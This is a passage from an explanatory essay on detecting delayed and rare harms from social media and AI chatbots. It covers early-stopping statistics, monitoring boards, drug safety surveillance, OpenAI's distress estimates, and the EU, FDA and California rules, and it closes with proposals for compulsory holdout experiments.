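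Some participants in that experiment stayed off the platform for six weeks and others for one. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports that the longer break improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. *Reason* concludes that evidence of harm to users is weak. That may be fair for the average adult, but a few people can have much larger effects than the average, and most of the lawsuits concern children and teenagers.

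Meta took part in the larger experiment, which is evidence that it did not avoid all such research. But the results on emotional state came out in April 2025, more than four years after the election.

The court cases have added little to the science. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta. The Los Angeles jury also found YouTube liable and awarded $6 million to a young user, according to NYU CCS's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). A judge later refused to overturn the verdict. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that jurors reviewed a study, which Meta later halted, in which using Facebook less reduced depression and anxiety. This description fits Project Mercury, though the article does not name it.

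In August 2026, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and that the school districts' claims continue. Neither the order nor the settlement determined whether Project Mercury's method was sound.

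### How repeated checks produce false results

Even a team with no stake in the result can mislead itself by deciding when to stop a study based on the results so far. Suppose a change to a chatbot has no effect. A standard test with a 5 percent threshold has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding one, but only if the team checks the result once, at a time fixed in advance. If the team checks repeatedly and stops as soon as the result looks significant, the chance of a false finding rises above 5 percent.

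| Number of equally spaced checks | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Five independent tests would give a 23 percent chance of at least one false finding. The figure for five checks is lower because each check reuses the data from the earlier ones. Half of the false findings are apparent improvements. A company that tests 1,000 useless changes and checks each one ten times would therefore release nearly 100 of them as improvements, instead of the 25 it would release if it checked each one once.

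Stopping early also exaggerates real effects. Suppose a change raises daily use by 0.2 percent, and a four-week test would measure this with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. After one week the team has a quarter of the data, so the standard error doubles to 0.2 points. The result is then significant only if the estimated gain is at least 1.96 × 0.2, or 0.39 percent. This happens about 17 percent of the time, and a team that stops there reports a gain at least 1.96 times the true one.

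Medical trials appear to show the same exaggeration. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that did not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. For example, if the completed trials showed a drug cut the risk of a heart attack by 20 percent, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43 percent. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit. The gap was largest among stopped trials that recorded fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks.

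Some statisticians objected that this comparison is unfair. Trials that happen to get very good early results are more likely to stop, so the completed trials exclude many of these lucky results and may understate the benefit. Combining both groups would give the best estimate of the average across many trials, but someone who reads only one trial that stopped early would still get too optimistic a figure. Trials that stop early for harm, as CAST did, can exaggerate the harm for the same reason.

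Technology companies have a related problem when they build a surrogate from old experiments. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams usually end ordinary experiments once they see a very large effect, good or bad. The experiments that continue for months therefore have mostly modest early effects. If a new chatbot version raises use by 10 percent in its first week, and none of the company's long experiments started with a gain above 2 percent, the company has no comparable case for predicting the later effect.

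### Stopping rules and monitoring boards

Researchers can check results early without raising the false-positive rate if they set stricter thresholds before they start. The table shows two standard sets of thresholds for a trial with five checks. At each check, the trial stops if the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the treatment did nothing, is below the threshold.

| Check | Unadjusted | Pocock boundary | O'Brien–Fleming boundary |
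|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Overall false-positive rate | 14% | 5% | 5% |

The Pocock boundary makes it easier to stop a trial at the first checks. Stopping early under the O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires overwhelming evidence, but its threshold at the end of the trial is almost as lenient as the usual one. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary suits a study of delayed effects better, because trials that use it seldom stop before those effects have had time to appear.

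Product teams often watch a dashboard every day without knowing in advance how many times they will look. Statisticians have developed tests that remain valid however often a team checks. Such a test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the change has an effect, at odds that are fair if it has none. If there is no effect, the gambler's money does not grow on average. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5 percent, because if more than one gambler in 20 could reach $20 and walk away, the average would exceed $1. A team that declares an effect only at the $20 mark can therefore check as often as it likes and stop whenever it wants.

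In return, the team needs stronger evidence. A common version requires an estimate at least three standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 for a single planned check. These methods are familiar in the industry. PracHub's *A/B Testing Design And Launch Decisions*, a job interview guide, lists several of them as remedies for "peeking".

None of these tests can detect an effect that has not happened yet. If a result crosses a boundary on the fifth day, the team can be confident that the change had an effect during those five days. The effect could still fade, grow or reverse, as it did in Facebook's year-long notification experiment. The statistical rule makes the team less likely to mistake chance for a real effect, but somebody still has to decide how long delayed effects would need to appear.

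In medicine, independent monitoring boards help decide whether to stop a trial early. An outside statistician prepares the interim results, and a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the product reviews them in private. The company and the doctors treating the patients normally do not see the comparison. The board can recommend continuing the trial, changing it, or stopping it because of benefit, harm or a negligible chance of a useful answer. A company that doesn't know the interim results can't easily end a trial because they are bad. It can still withdraw its money for other reasons, but outsiders would notice that the board had not recommended stopping.

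In an A/B test, the people who built a feature can usually see the results and may also decide when the test ends. Meta's settlement with the states introduces some outside supervision. According to Bansal and Hendrix, an independent auditor will have access to the company's staff, raw data and internal documents, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

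The settlement's auditor checks whether Meta carries out the agreed changes, such as limits on teenagers' use at night, whereas a monitoring board would decide whether an experiment on users should continue. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects the audit reports to be confidential, which would keep parents from seeing the data. Arturo Béjar, who formerly led child safety work at Meta, argues that somebody independent must measure the harm young people experience. That would come closer to measuring the final outcome than an audit of the settlement's terms.

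### Why a developer may stop sooner than its users would want

A developer pays for a delay immediately, while most of the cost of a late harm falls on users. Suppose a company's new chatbot version did well in a two-week test but has a 10 percent chance of causing a harm that would appear only after six months. That harm would cost users $100 million and the company $10 million as some users leave. Waiting six months to find out would cost the company $5 million in lost revenue and users $3 million in delayed improvements.

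| | Company | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | $5 million | $3 million |
| Expected loss avoided | 10% × $10 million = $1 million | 10% × $100 million = $10 million |
| Net result of waiting | −$4 million | +$7 million |

Waiting would leave the company and its users $3 million better off in total, but the company itself would be worse off. These figures are invented, and different ones could change the conclusion. If the chance of harm were only 2 percent, waiting would cost users $3 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million, so an immediate release would be better for both the company and its users.

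Findings of harm can also be used against a company in court. Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, notes that work by the social scientists Meta hired to study its effects on users became a liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*, any internal debate about features that increase use is now potential evidence of a defective design, and AI companies face the same risk. Studying a product already on sale is especially risky for a company, because a finding of harm suggests that the product has been harming people for years.

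Testimony in the Meta cases suggests how this risk can affect research. MLex (2026) reports that Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, told the New Mexico jury that a company lawyer had the final say on how to do the work. Béjar testified in Tennessee that Meta had restricted access to a large internal study of young Instagram users' harmful experiences. A senior Meta data analyst defended keeping user research private, telling the same jury that a famous leak had shown how easily others misrepresent it. His worry is understandable, but keeping research private prevents outsiders from correcting the company's own misreadings.

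Legal risk can also be a reason to continue a study. A company that finds a harm early and fixes it may face fewer claims than one that waits for users to discover it. Companies have the strongest incentive to avoid research when they expect to keep selling the product regardless of the results. Courts could weaken that incentive by penalising companies for failing to investigate obvious risks as well as for failing to act on known ones.

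Targets for daily use create the same incentive as legal risk. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a former Meta data scientist's testimony that hardly any teenagers had switched on Instagram's reminder to take a break, and that Meta rejected a proposal to turn it on by default because of the effect on core metrics. A longer study of teenagers' sleep or mood would not have changed that decision unless Meta also weighed those outcomes against the metrics.

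Documents from OpenAI show similar pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo included the goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by year's end.

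That left less than three months. A six-month delay to look for harms could make a team miss the target, whereas a harm that took a year to appear would come too late to affect it. The target used the same kind of measure that had favoured the flattering GPT-4o update in April. OpenAI says it pays attention to return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful, and describes its aim as "healthy engagement". The memo is evidence of pressure to increase use, but it doesn't show that OpenAI shortened or cancelled a study. OpenAI had also helped run the four-week trial with MIT and published its finding that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes.

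Competition makes it harder for a company to delay a release for testing when its rivals do not. If some rival releases a new version almost every week, a company that spends a year testing one version may lose users to products tested for less time, and its caution would then protect fewer people. Meta made a similar argument in an open letter after its settlement, urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same protections for teenagers. Meta has a financial stake in their response, since about $5 billion of the settlement depends on competitors accepting similar obligations, but its position does show why a rule is easier to follow when it applies to every company.

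Finally, the product may be replaced before the study ends. Suppose researchers had started a year-long trial of ChatGPT's default model in late March 2025. OpenAI replaced that version on 25 April, restored it within days, replaced it with GPT-5 in August and updated the model again in October. In August, a manager could reasonably have objected to paying for seven more months of data about a model that was no longer the default.

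### When stopping early is the right decision

Continuing a trial can harm the people in it. The monitoring board of the HIV trial ACTG 320 recommended ending it early, in February 1997, because indinavir had roughly halved the rate of AIDS or death and patients in the comparison group needed it too. More of them would have died if the board had waited for a more precise estimate. The trial also measured the outcome that mattered, so the board did not have to guess whether an early improvement in a surrogate would last.

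A long AI study could create a similar problem. A year-long study that required some users to stay on GPT-4o after August 2025 would have kept them on a model that psychiatrists considered less safe than GPT-5. Still, the workshop participants quoted by Sigerson and colleagues thought a few long experiments were worth running despite their drawbacks, and at least seven platforms have tested single features for three months or more.

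Stopping early is easiest to justify when the benefit is large, the measure is close to the final outcome, and a delayed harm is unlikely. ACTG 320 met the first two conditions, and its patients faced such a high risk of death that a possible later side effect mattered less. A two-week rise in daily use meets none of these conditions by itself. When a company can't tell whether a delayed harm is likely, it can release the new version but keep a holdout group on the old one, so that it can continue comparing the two.

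A result about a retired model may be useless if it concerns a fault that the next model does not share. We would learn little about GPT-5 from a year of data on how often GPT-4o made arithmetic mistakes. But some findings concern habits that can outlast a model, such as flattery or reliance on a chatbot for company. The MIT lab that had studied dependence on GPT-4o later tested GPT-5 and found that it responded much better in simulated mental health crises, but still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

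Researchers can also choose questions that do not depend on one version of a model. The trial in which people gave up AI assistants measured the effect of having assistants at all, so replacing a model halfway through would not have ruined the comparison. A developer could also randomly assign users to a more flattering or a more neutral style and keep that difference each time it changed the underlying model. After a year, it would know whether the style had helped or harmed users, though not what effect any single model had.

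## Monitoring for slow and rare harms after release

Even a trial that runs to its planned end can miss a rare harm. About 18,000 people took part in the main trial of Pradaxa, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in October 2010 to prevent strokes. A side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 would probably not have occurred in that trial. By August 2011, about 371,000 Americans had received prescriptions for Pradaxa, enough for several such cases. Regulators therefore keep looking for side effects after they approve a drug, using voluntary reports and health records.

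### Side-effect reports and health records

Doctors and patients can send the FDA a report when they suspect a drug has harmed someone. Voluntary reporting is cheap and can reveal a side effect nobody thought to look for. It works best when the harm is unusual and follows quickly, such as liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old a week after starting a new drug. It is bad at detecting harms that are already common among the people taking the drug, such as the deaths that encainide and flecainide caused.

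The number of reports can also be misleading. In 2011 the FDA was receiving reports of serious and sometimes fatal bleeding in patients on the blood thinner Pradaxa. In the trial, Pradaxa had caused major bleeding about as often as warfarin, an older blood thinner. The FDA (2011) explained that comparing the number of reports for the two drugs would be of little use. Warfarin had been on sale for over 50 years and was well known to cause bleeding, so people seldom reported bleeding in patients who took it. Suppose each drug causes 1,000 serious bleeds, and doctors report one in 10 on the new drug but only one in 100 on the old one. The new drug then gets 100 reports and the old one 10, though they cause the same number of bleeds.

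Publicity increases reporting of adverse events, and so does wider use of a drug. According to the FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*, a rise in total reports probably reflects better reporting. The same case can also appear twice if both the patient and the manufacturer report it to the FDA. In 2026 the FDA began replacing its separate databases for drugs, vaccines and devices with a single system, but the law firm Reed Smith notes that the agency still warns users about the limits of the data.

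Reports of people who bled after taking a drug can't show on their own that the drug causes bleeding. The FDA also needs to know how many people took the drug and how many similar people would have bled without it. In active surveillance, it estimates both numbers from insurance claims, which record prescriptions and hospital stays whether or not anyone suspects a connection.

The FDA first used this method for Pradaxa in a pilot programme called Mini-Sentinel. The Sentinel Initiative reports that bleeding did not appear to be more common among new users of Pradaxa than among new users of warfarin. In 2014 the agency repeated the comparison with more than 134,000 Medicare patients aged 65 or older. The table gives the results (FDA, 2014), with rates per 1,000 patients per year. A hazard ratio above 1 means the event was more common on Pradaxa.

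| Event | Pradaxa | Warfarin | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke caused by a clot | 11.3 | 13.9 | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.96) |
| Bleeding in the skull | 3.3 | 9.6 | 0.34 (0.26 to 0.46) |
| Major stomach or bowel bleeding | 34.2 | 26.5 | 1.28 (1.14 to 1.44) |
| Heart attack | 15.7 | 16.9 | 0.92 (0.78 to 1.08) |
| Death from any cause | 32.6 | 37.8 | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96) |

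The people filing reports were right that Pradaxa could cause serious bleeding, but without a comparison group, their reports could not have shown that patients on warfarin were more likely to die. Mini-Sentinel compared the two drugs but wrongly found that stomach and bowel bleeding was less common with Pradaxa. It included only about 10,600 people on the drug, many of them younger, and allowed less adjustment for differences between the two groups of patients. A comparison group is therefore necessary, but without randomisation it can still give the wrong answer.

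The Medicare study also provides little evidence about slow harms, because it followed its 134,000 patients for an average of just over three months (37,500 patient-years in total).

### OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users

AI companies have their own versions of voluntary reports, such as complaints, thumbs-down clicks and newspaper stories. They can also search all users' conversations for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates from such a search.

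| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so 0.07 percent of them would be about 350,000 people. Some users appear in more than one row.

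To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of each problem and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. A detection system then flagged conversations that seemed to fit. OpenAI says these initial estimates may change substantially, and that a system sensitive enough to catch most real cases will also flag some people who are well.

When a problem is this rare, small error rates can greatly distort estimates of how common it is. Suppose 0.025 percent of users have real signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users. It would correctly flag 0.02 percent of all users and wrongly flag 0.05 percent, for a total of 0.07 percent, so most flagged users would not have real signs. If the system instead made no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the same 0.07 percent would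 mean that 0.14 percent of users had real signs. OpenAI gave no error rates that would help distinguish between these possibilities.

A weekly figure also does not show how many people are affected over a longer period. The share of regular users affected in a year is between 0.07 percent, if the same people show signs every week, and 52 times that, or 3.6 percent, if they are different people each week. A small group with lasting illness needs very different health services from a large group with brief episodes.

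The estimates can't show whether ChatGPT makes people ill, though they are often cited as evidence about it. People developed psychosis and mania long before chatbots existed, and someone in a manic episode may stay up all night typing to one. Comparing 0.07 percent with the rate in the general population would not help much, because doctors diagnose people by examining them, while OpenAI's system only reads what they type. To measure ChatGPT's effect, the company would need to know how many of the same people would have become ill without it, or with a different version of it.

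The estimates also don't show what happened to anyone afterward. A user whose condition worsens may be admitted to hospital and stop writing to ChatGPT, which would lower the weekly figure. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations has a similar gap, because it rated transcripts without following up with the users.

OpenAI published the estimates along with evidence that an updated GPT-5 handled these conversations better. In recent use, the model gave 65 percent fewer undesirable answers in difficult mental health conversations than the August version had. On deliberately hard test conversations, automated graders judged 92 percent of its answers acceptable, up from 27 percent. Clinicians who compared it with GPT-4o found 39 percent fewer undesirable answers, although they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the kind of conversation. These improvements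 are large, but they are in the quality of the model's answers, which is a surrogate for the final outcome of whether fewer people become seriously ill or harm themselves.

Changes in a monthly estimate would be hard to interpret. OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones as its definitions and tools change, and the mix of users changes too. A fairer comparison would run the same detection system in the same week on both groups in an A/B test.

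### How many people a comparison would need

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version raises the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania by a fifth, from 0.07 to 0.084 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting such a rise, using the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of people needed is about

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

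Here p₁ is the share of users flagged with the old version (0.0007) and p₂ is the share flagged with the new one (0.00084). Each group needs about 616,000 people. The company would then expect about 431 flagged users with the old version and 518 with the new one. With a tenth as many people, it would expect 43 and 52, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The size needed falls quickly if the harm is larger or more common:

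| Increase to detect | People per group, starting from 0.07% | People per group, starting from 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,350,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 20% | 616,000 | 287,000 |
| 50% | 112,000 | 52,000 |
| 100% | 34,000 | 16,000 |

Two groups of 616,000 would together be about a quarter of 1 percent of ChatGPT's users in spring 2025, so OpenAI could easily run this comparison. University researchers could not, because paying each participant $10 would cost over $12 million and they would still need OpenAI to assign the versions. Even with Meta's help, the deactivation experiment before the 2020 election recruited only about 35,000 people. Two groups of half that size would be too small to reliably detect a doubling.

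False alarms increase the number of people needed. In the example where 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points are false alarms, a 20 percent rise in real cases would raise the flagged share only to 0.074 percent, and detecting that would take about 7 million people in each group. A company could reduce this number by having clinicians check the flagged conversations without knowing which version each user had. In the smaller experiment, they would need to check fewer than a thousand conversations.

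The two versions might also lead people to write different things. A warmer chatbot that asks how someone has been sleeping may prompt them to mention symptoms they wouldn't have mentioned to a colder one. Its users would then look worse in the data even if they were just as healthy, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this error.

To avoid relying on what people tell the chatbot, researchers would have to measure the final outcome from another source, such as psychiatric hospital admissions. Drug regulators can do this because insurance claims list both the prescription and the hospital stay. No comparable database covers chatbots, because OpenAI holds the records of which version each person used, while insurers hold the records of hospital stays.

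Comparing ratings would be much cheaper, but it would miss this kind of harm. In internal tests of a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without it. That was good news for the company, because the feature did not spoil ordinary conversations, but a developer who judged the feature by user preference would have seen no reason to keep it.

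### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the broadest monitoring duties, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An all-purpose chatbot used for conversation is usually not high-risk. Separate duties cover the most capable general-purpose models.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a plan for collecting and reviewing experience of its use, to find out whether the system needs correcting. The provider must collect data for as long as the system is in use, which helps with detecting slow harms, but it may choose what to collect. It could comply by tracking error rates and complaints, without comparing people who used the system with people who did not.

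Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to someone's health, to national authorities. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for some kinds of widespread or critical failure. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

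This procedure suits a sudden failure, such as an AI device giving the wrong dose, much better than a gradual harm, because no single case of gradual harm shows a causal link. If a tutoring system left thousands of pupils slightly worse at maths, or a clinical system slightly raised the number of strokes, nobody would have an incident to report. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice published with draft guidance on Article 73, lists early detection of risks as one aim. But detecting slow harms would take a comparison that the article doesn't require.

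The AI Act originally applied Articles 72 and 73 from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems but did not list these two articles among the postponed rules. It did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until those dates, the monitoring duties cover few if any systems, and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same dates as the start of incident reporting.

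The regulation also replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one, which the Commission will publish in guidance by September 2027. It clarified that a system already on the market before the new dates generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. As a result, providers may never have to look for slow harms in systems that have been in use for years, where such harms are easiest to find.

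In the United States, the FDA regulates AI sold for medical purposes, such as systems that mark growths during a colonoscopy. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. But if a colonoscopy system misses a growth that becomes cancer six years later, the patient's doctor is unlikely to suspect the software. For some higher-risk devices, the FDA can order the manufacturer to run a study after approval. These studies may have a comparison group but usually last no more than three years. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use.

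California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. As enacted, the law also requires operators, starting in July 2027, to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

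The number of referrals will be as hard to interpret as the FDA's count of side effects. It will rise if more users are in distress, but also if the company gains users or gets better at noticing distress. A company that made no referrals could have few users in distress or could be failing to detect them. The count would be more useful alongside the number of users and an estimate of how many cases the company misses.

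| | What the company must report | Comparison group required? | Final outcome covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | No | Deaths and serious harm, case by case |
| FDA, medical devices | Deaths and serious injuries | No, unless the FDA orders a study with one | Deaths and serious injuries, case by case |
| California, companion chatbots | Referrals to crisis services | No | No |

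### Proposals to make holdouts compulsory

The most specific proposal for requiring a comparison group comes from research on social media. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms continuously run holdout experiments of 12 months or longer on their recommendation systems. Platforms would have to publish aggregate, anonymized results, and an independent auditor would check the experiments. The expert group behind the proposal included researchers and people from industry.

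The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that if the public could see that users with a year's worth of changes were less satisfied than users without them, a platform would have a reason to avoid such changes. The institute also wants platforms to publish how they measure long-term value to users and how they judge their product teams. A team whose bonus depends on this month's clicks may otherwise ignore what the holdout finds a year later.

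The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that Europe's existing Digital Services Act could accommodate holdouts. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their recommendation systems (Articles 34 and 35) and to undergo independent audits (Article 37). It does not mention holdouts, but regulators could treat them as a leading way of assessing risk. The institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that the European Commission used concepts from the proposals in its guidelines on protecting minors. The same articles could also apply to some chatbots. Under the July 2026 regulation, an AI system that counts as a very large platform or search engine, or is built into one, is assessed first through the Act's risk assessments and audits.

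A compulsory holdout could be large enough to detect fairly rare harms. Detecting the rise from 0.07 to 0.084 percent would take a holdout of only about 280,000 people, because everyone outside the holdout serves as the other group. The Digital Services Act defines a very large platform as one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the holdout would be at most about 0.6 percent of such a platform's monthly EU users.

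But a holdout compares this year's product with last year's. If both versions make people equally lonelier, the comparison will show no difference. The choice of outcome also matters, because a requirement to report only users' satisfaction could favour a flattering chatbot. The institute's separate recommendation that platforms measure harms to people at particular risk would help if platforms also measured those harms in the holdout.

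Cost is a weaker objection for large platforms than for small ones. Both would have to keep an old model running and secure for a year, but a small platform might have too few users to learn much from doing so. Limiting the requirement to very large services, as the Digital Services Act already does for risk assessments, would avoid most of this problem.

The strength of the privacy objection depends on what is measured. Counting how many people in each group still use the product requires no new data. Searching their conversations for signs of psychosis is far more intrusive, and linking their accounts to hospital records would be even more so. Publishing only totals keeps individuals' data from the public, but doesn't protect it from a leak or from misuse inside the company. Asking permission to link records would be fairer, but people who are ill or distrustful may refuse more often, and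 they may be the people the study most needs to include.

Consent is the hardest problem, as TikTok's experiment shows. A holdout that excludes users from every change also excludes them from new safety measures. In a letter to the company, published by the US Senate (2026), Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal accepted that companies commonly test whether safety measures work, but objected that TikTok had included minors and seemed mainly interested in the effect on use. According to the letter, the 16-year-old in the group without the safeguard saw 7,563 videos in his last two weeks. By TikTok's count, 73 percent had themes such as sadness or personal struggle, and nearly 10 percent broke the platform's rules. The senators asked whether anyone had assessed the risk beforehand and whether the company had considered leaving minors out.

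A law could exempt safety measures from holdouts, but then nobody would learn whether those measures work over the long term. Excluding minors from holdouts would ensure that none of them are denied a safeguard, but it would also remove the evidence about the age group that most worries parents and courts. A company could instead introduce a safety measure to all users in stages, in random order, over a few weeks. That would show whether the measure reduced exposure to harmful material, but not whether it affected anyone's health a year later.

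For longer comparisons, companies could ask adults to volunteer, tell them what they might miss, and let them leave at any time. They could also authorize an outside board to end the experiment. The auditor in the *Better Feeds* proposal would check how a holdout was built and reported, but an audit after 12 months would be too late to protect someone harmed in the first month.
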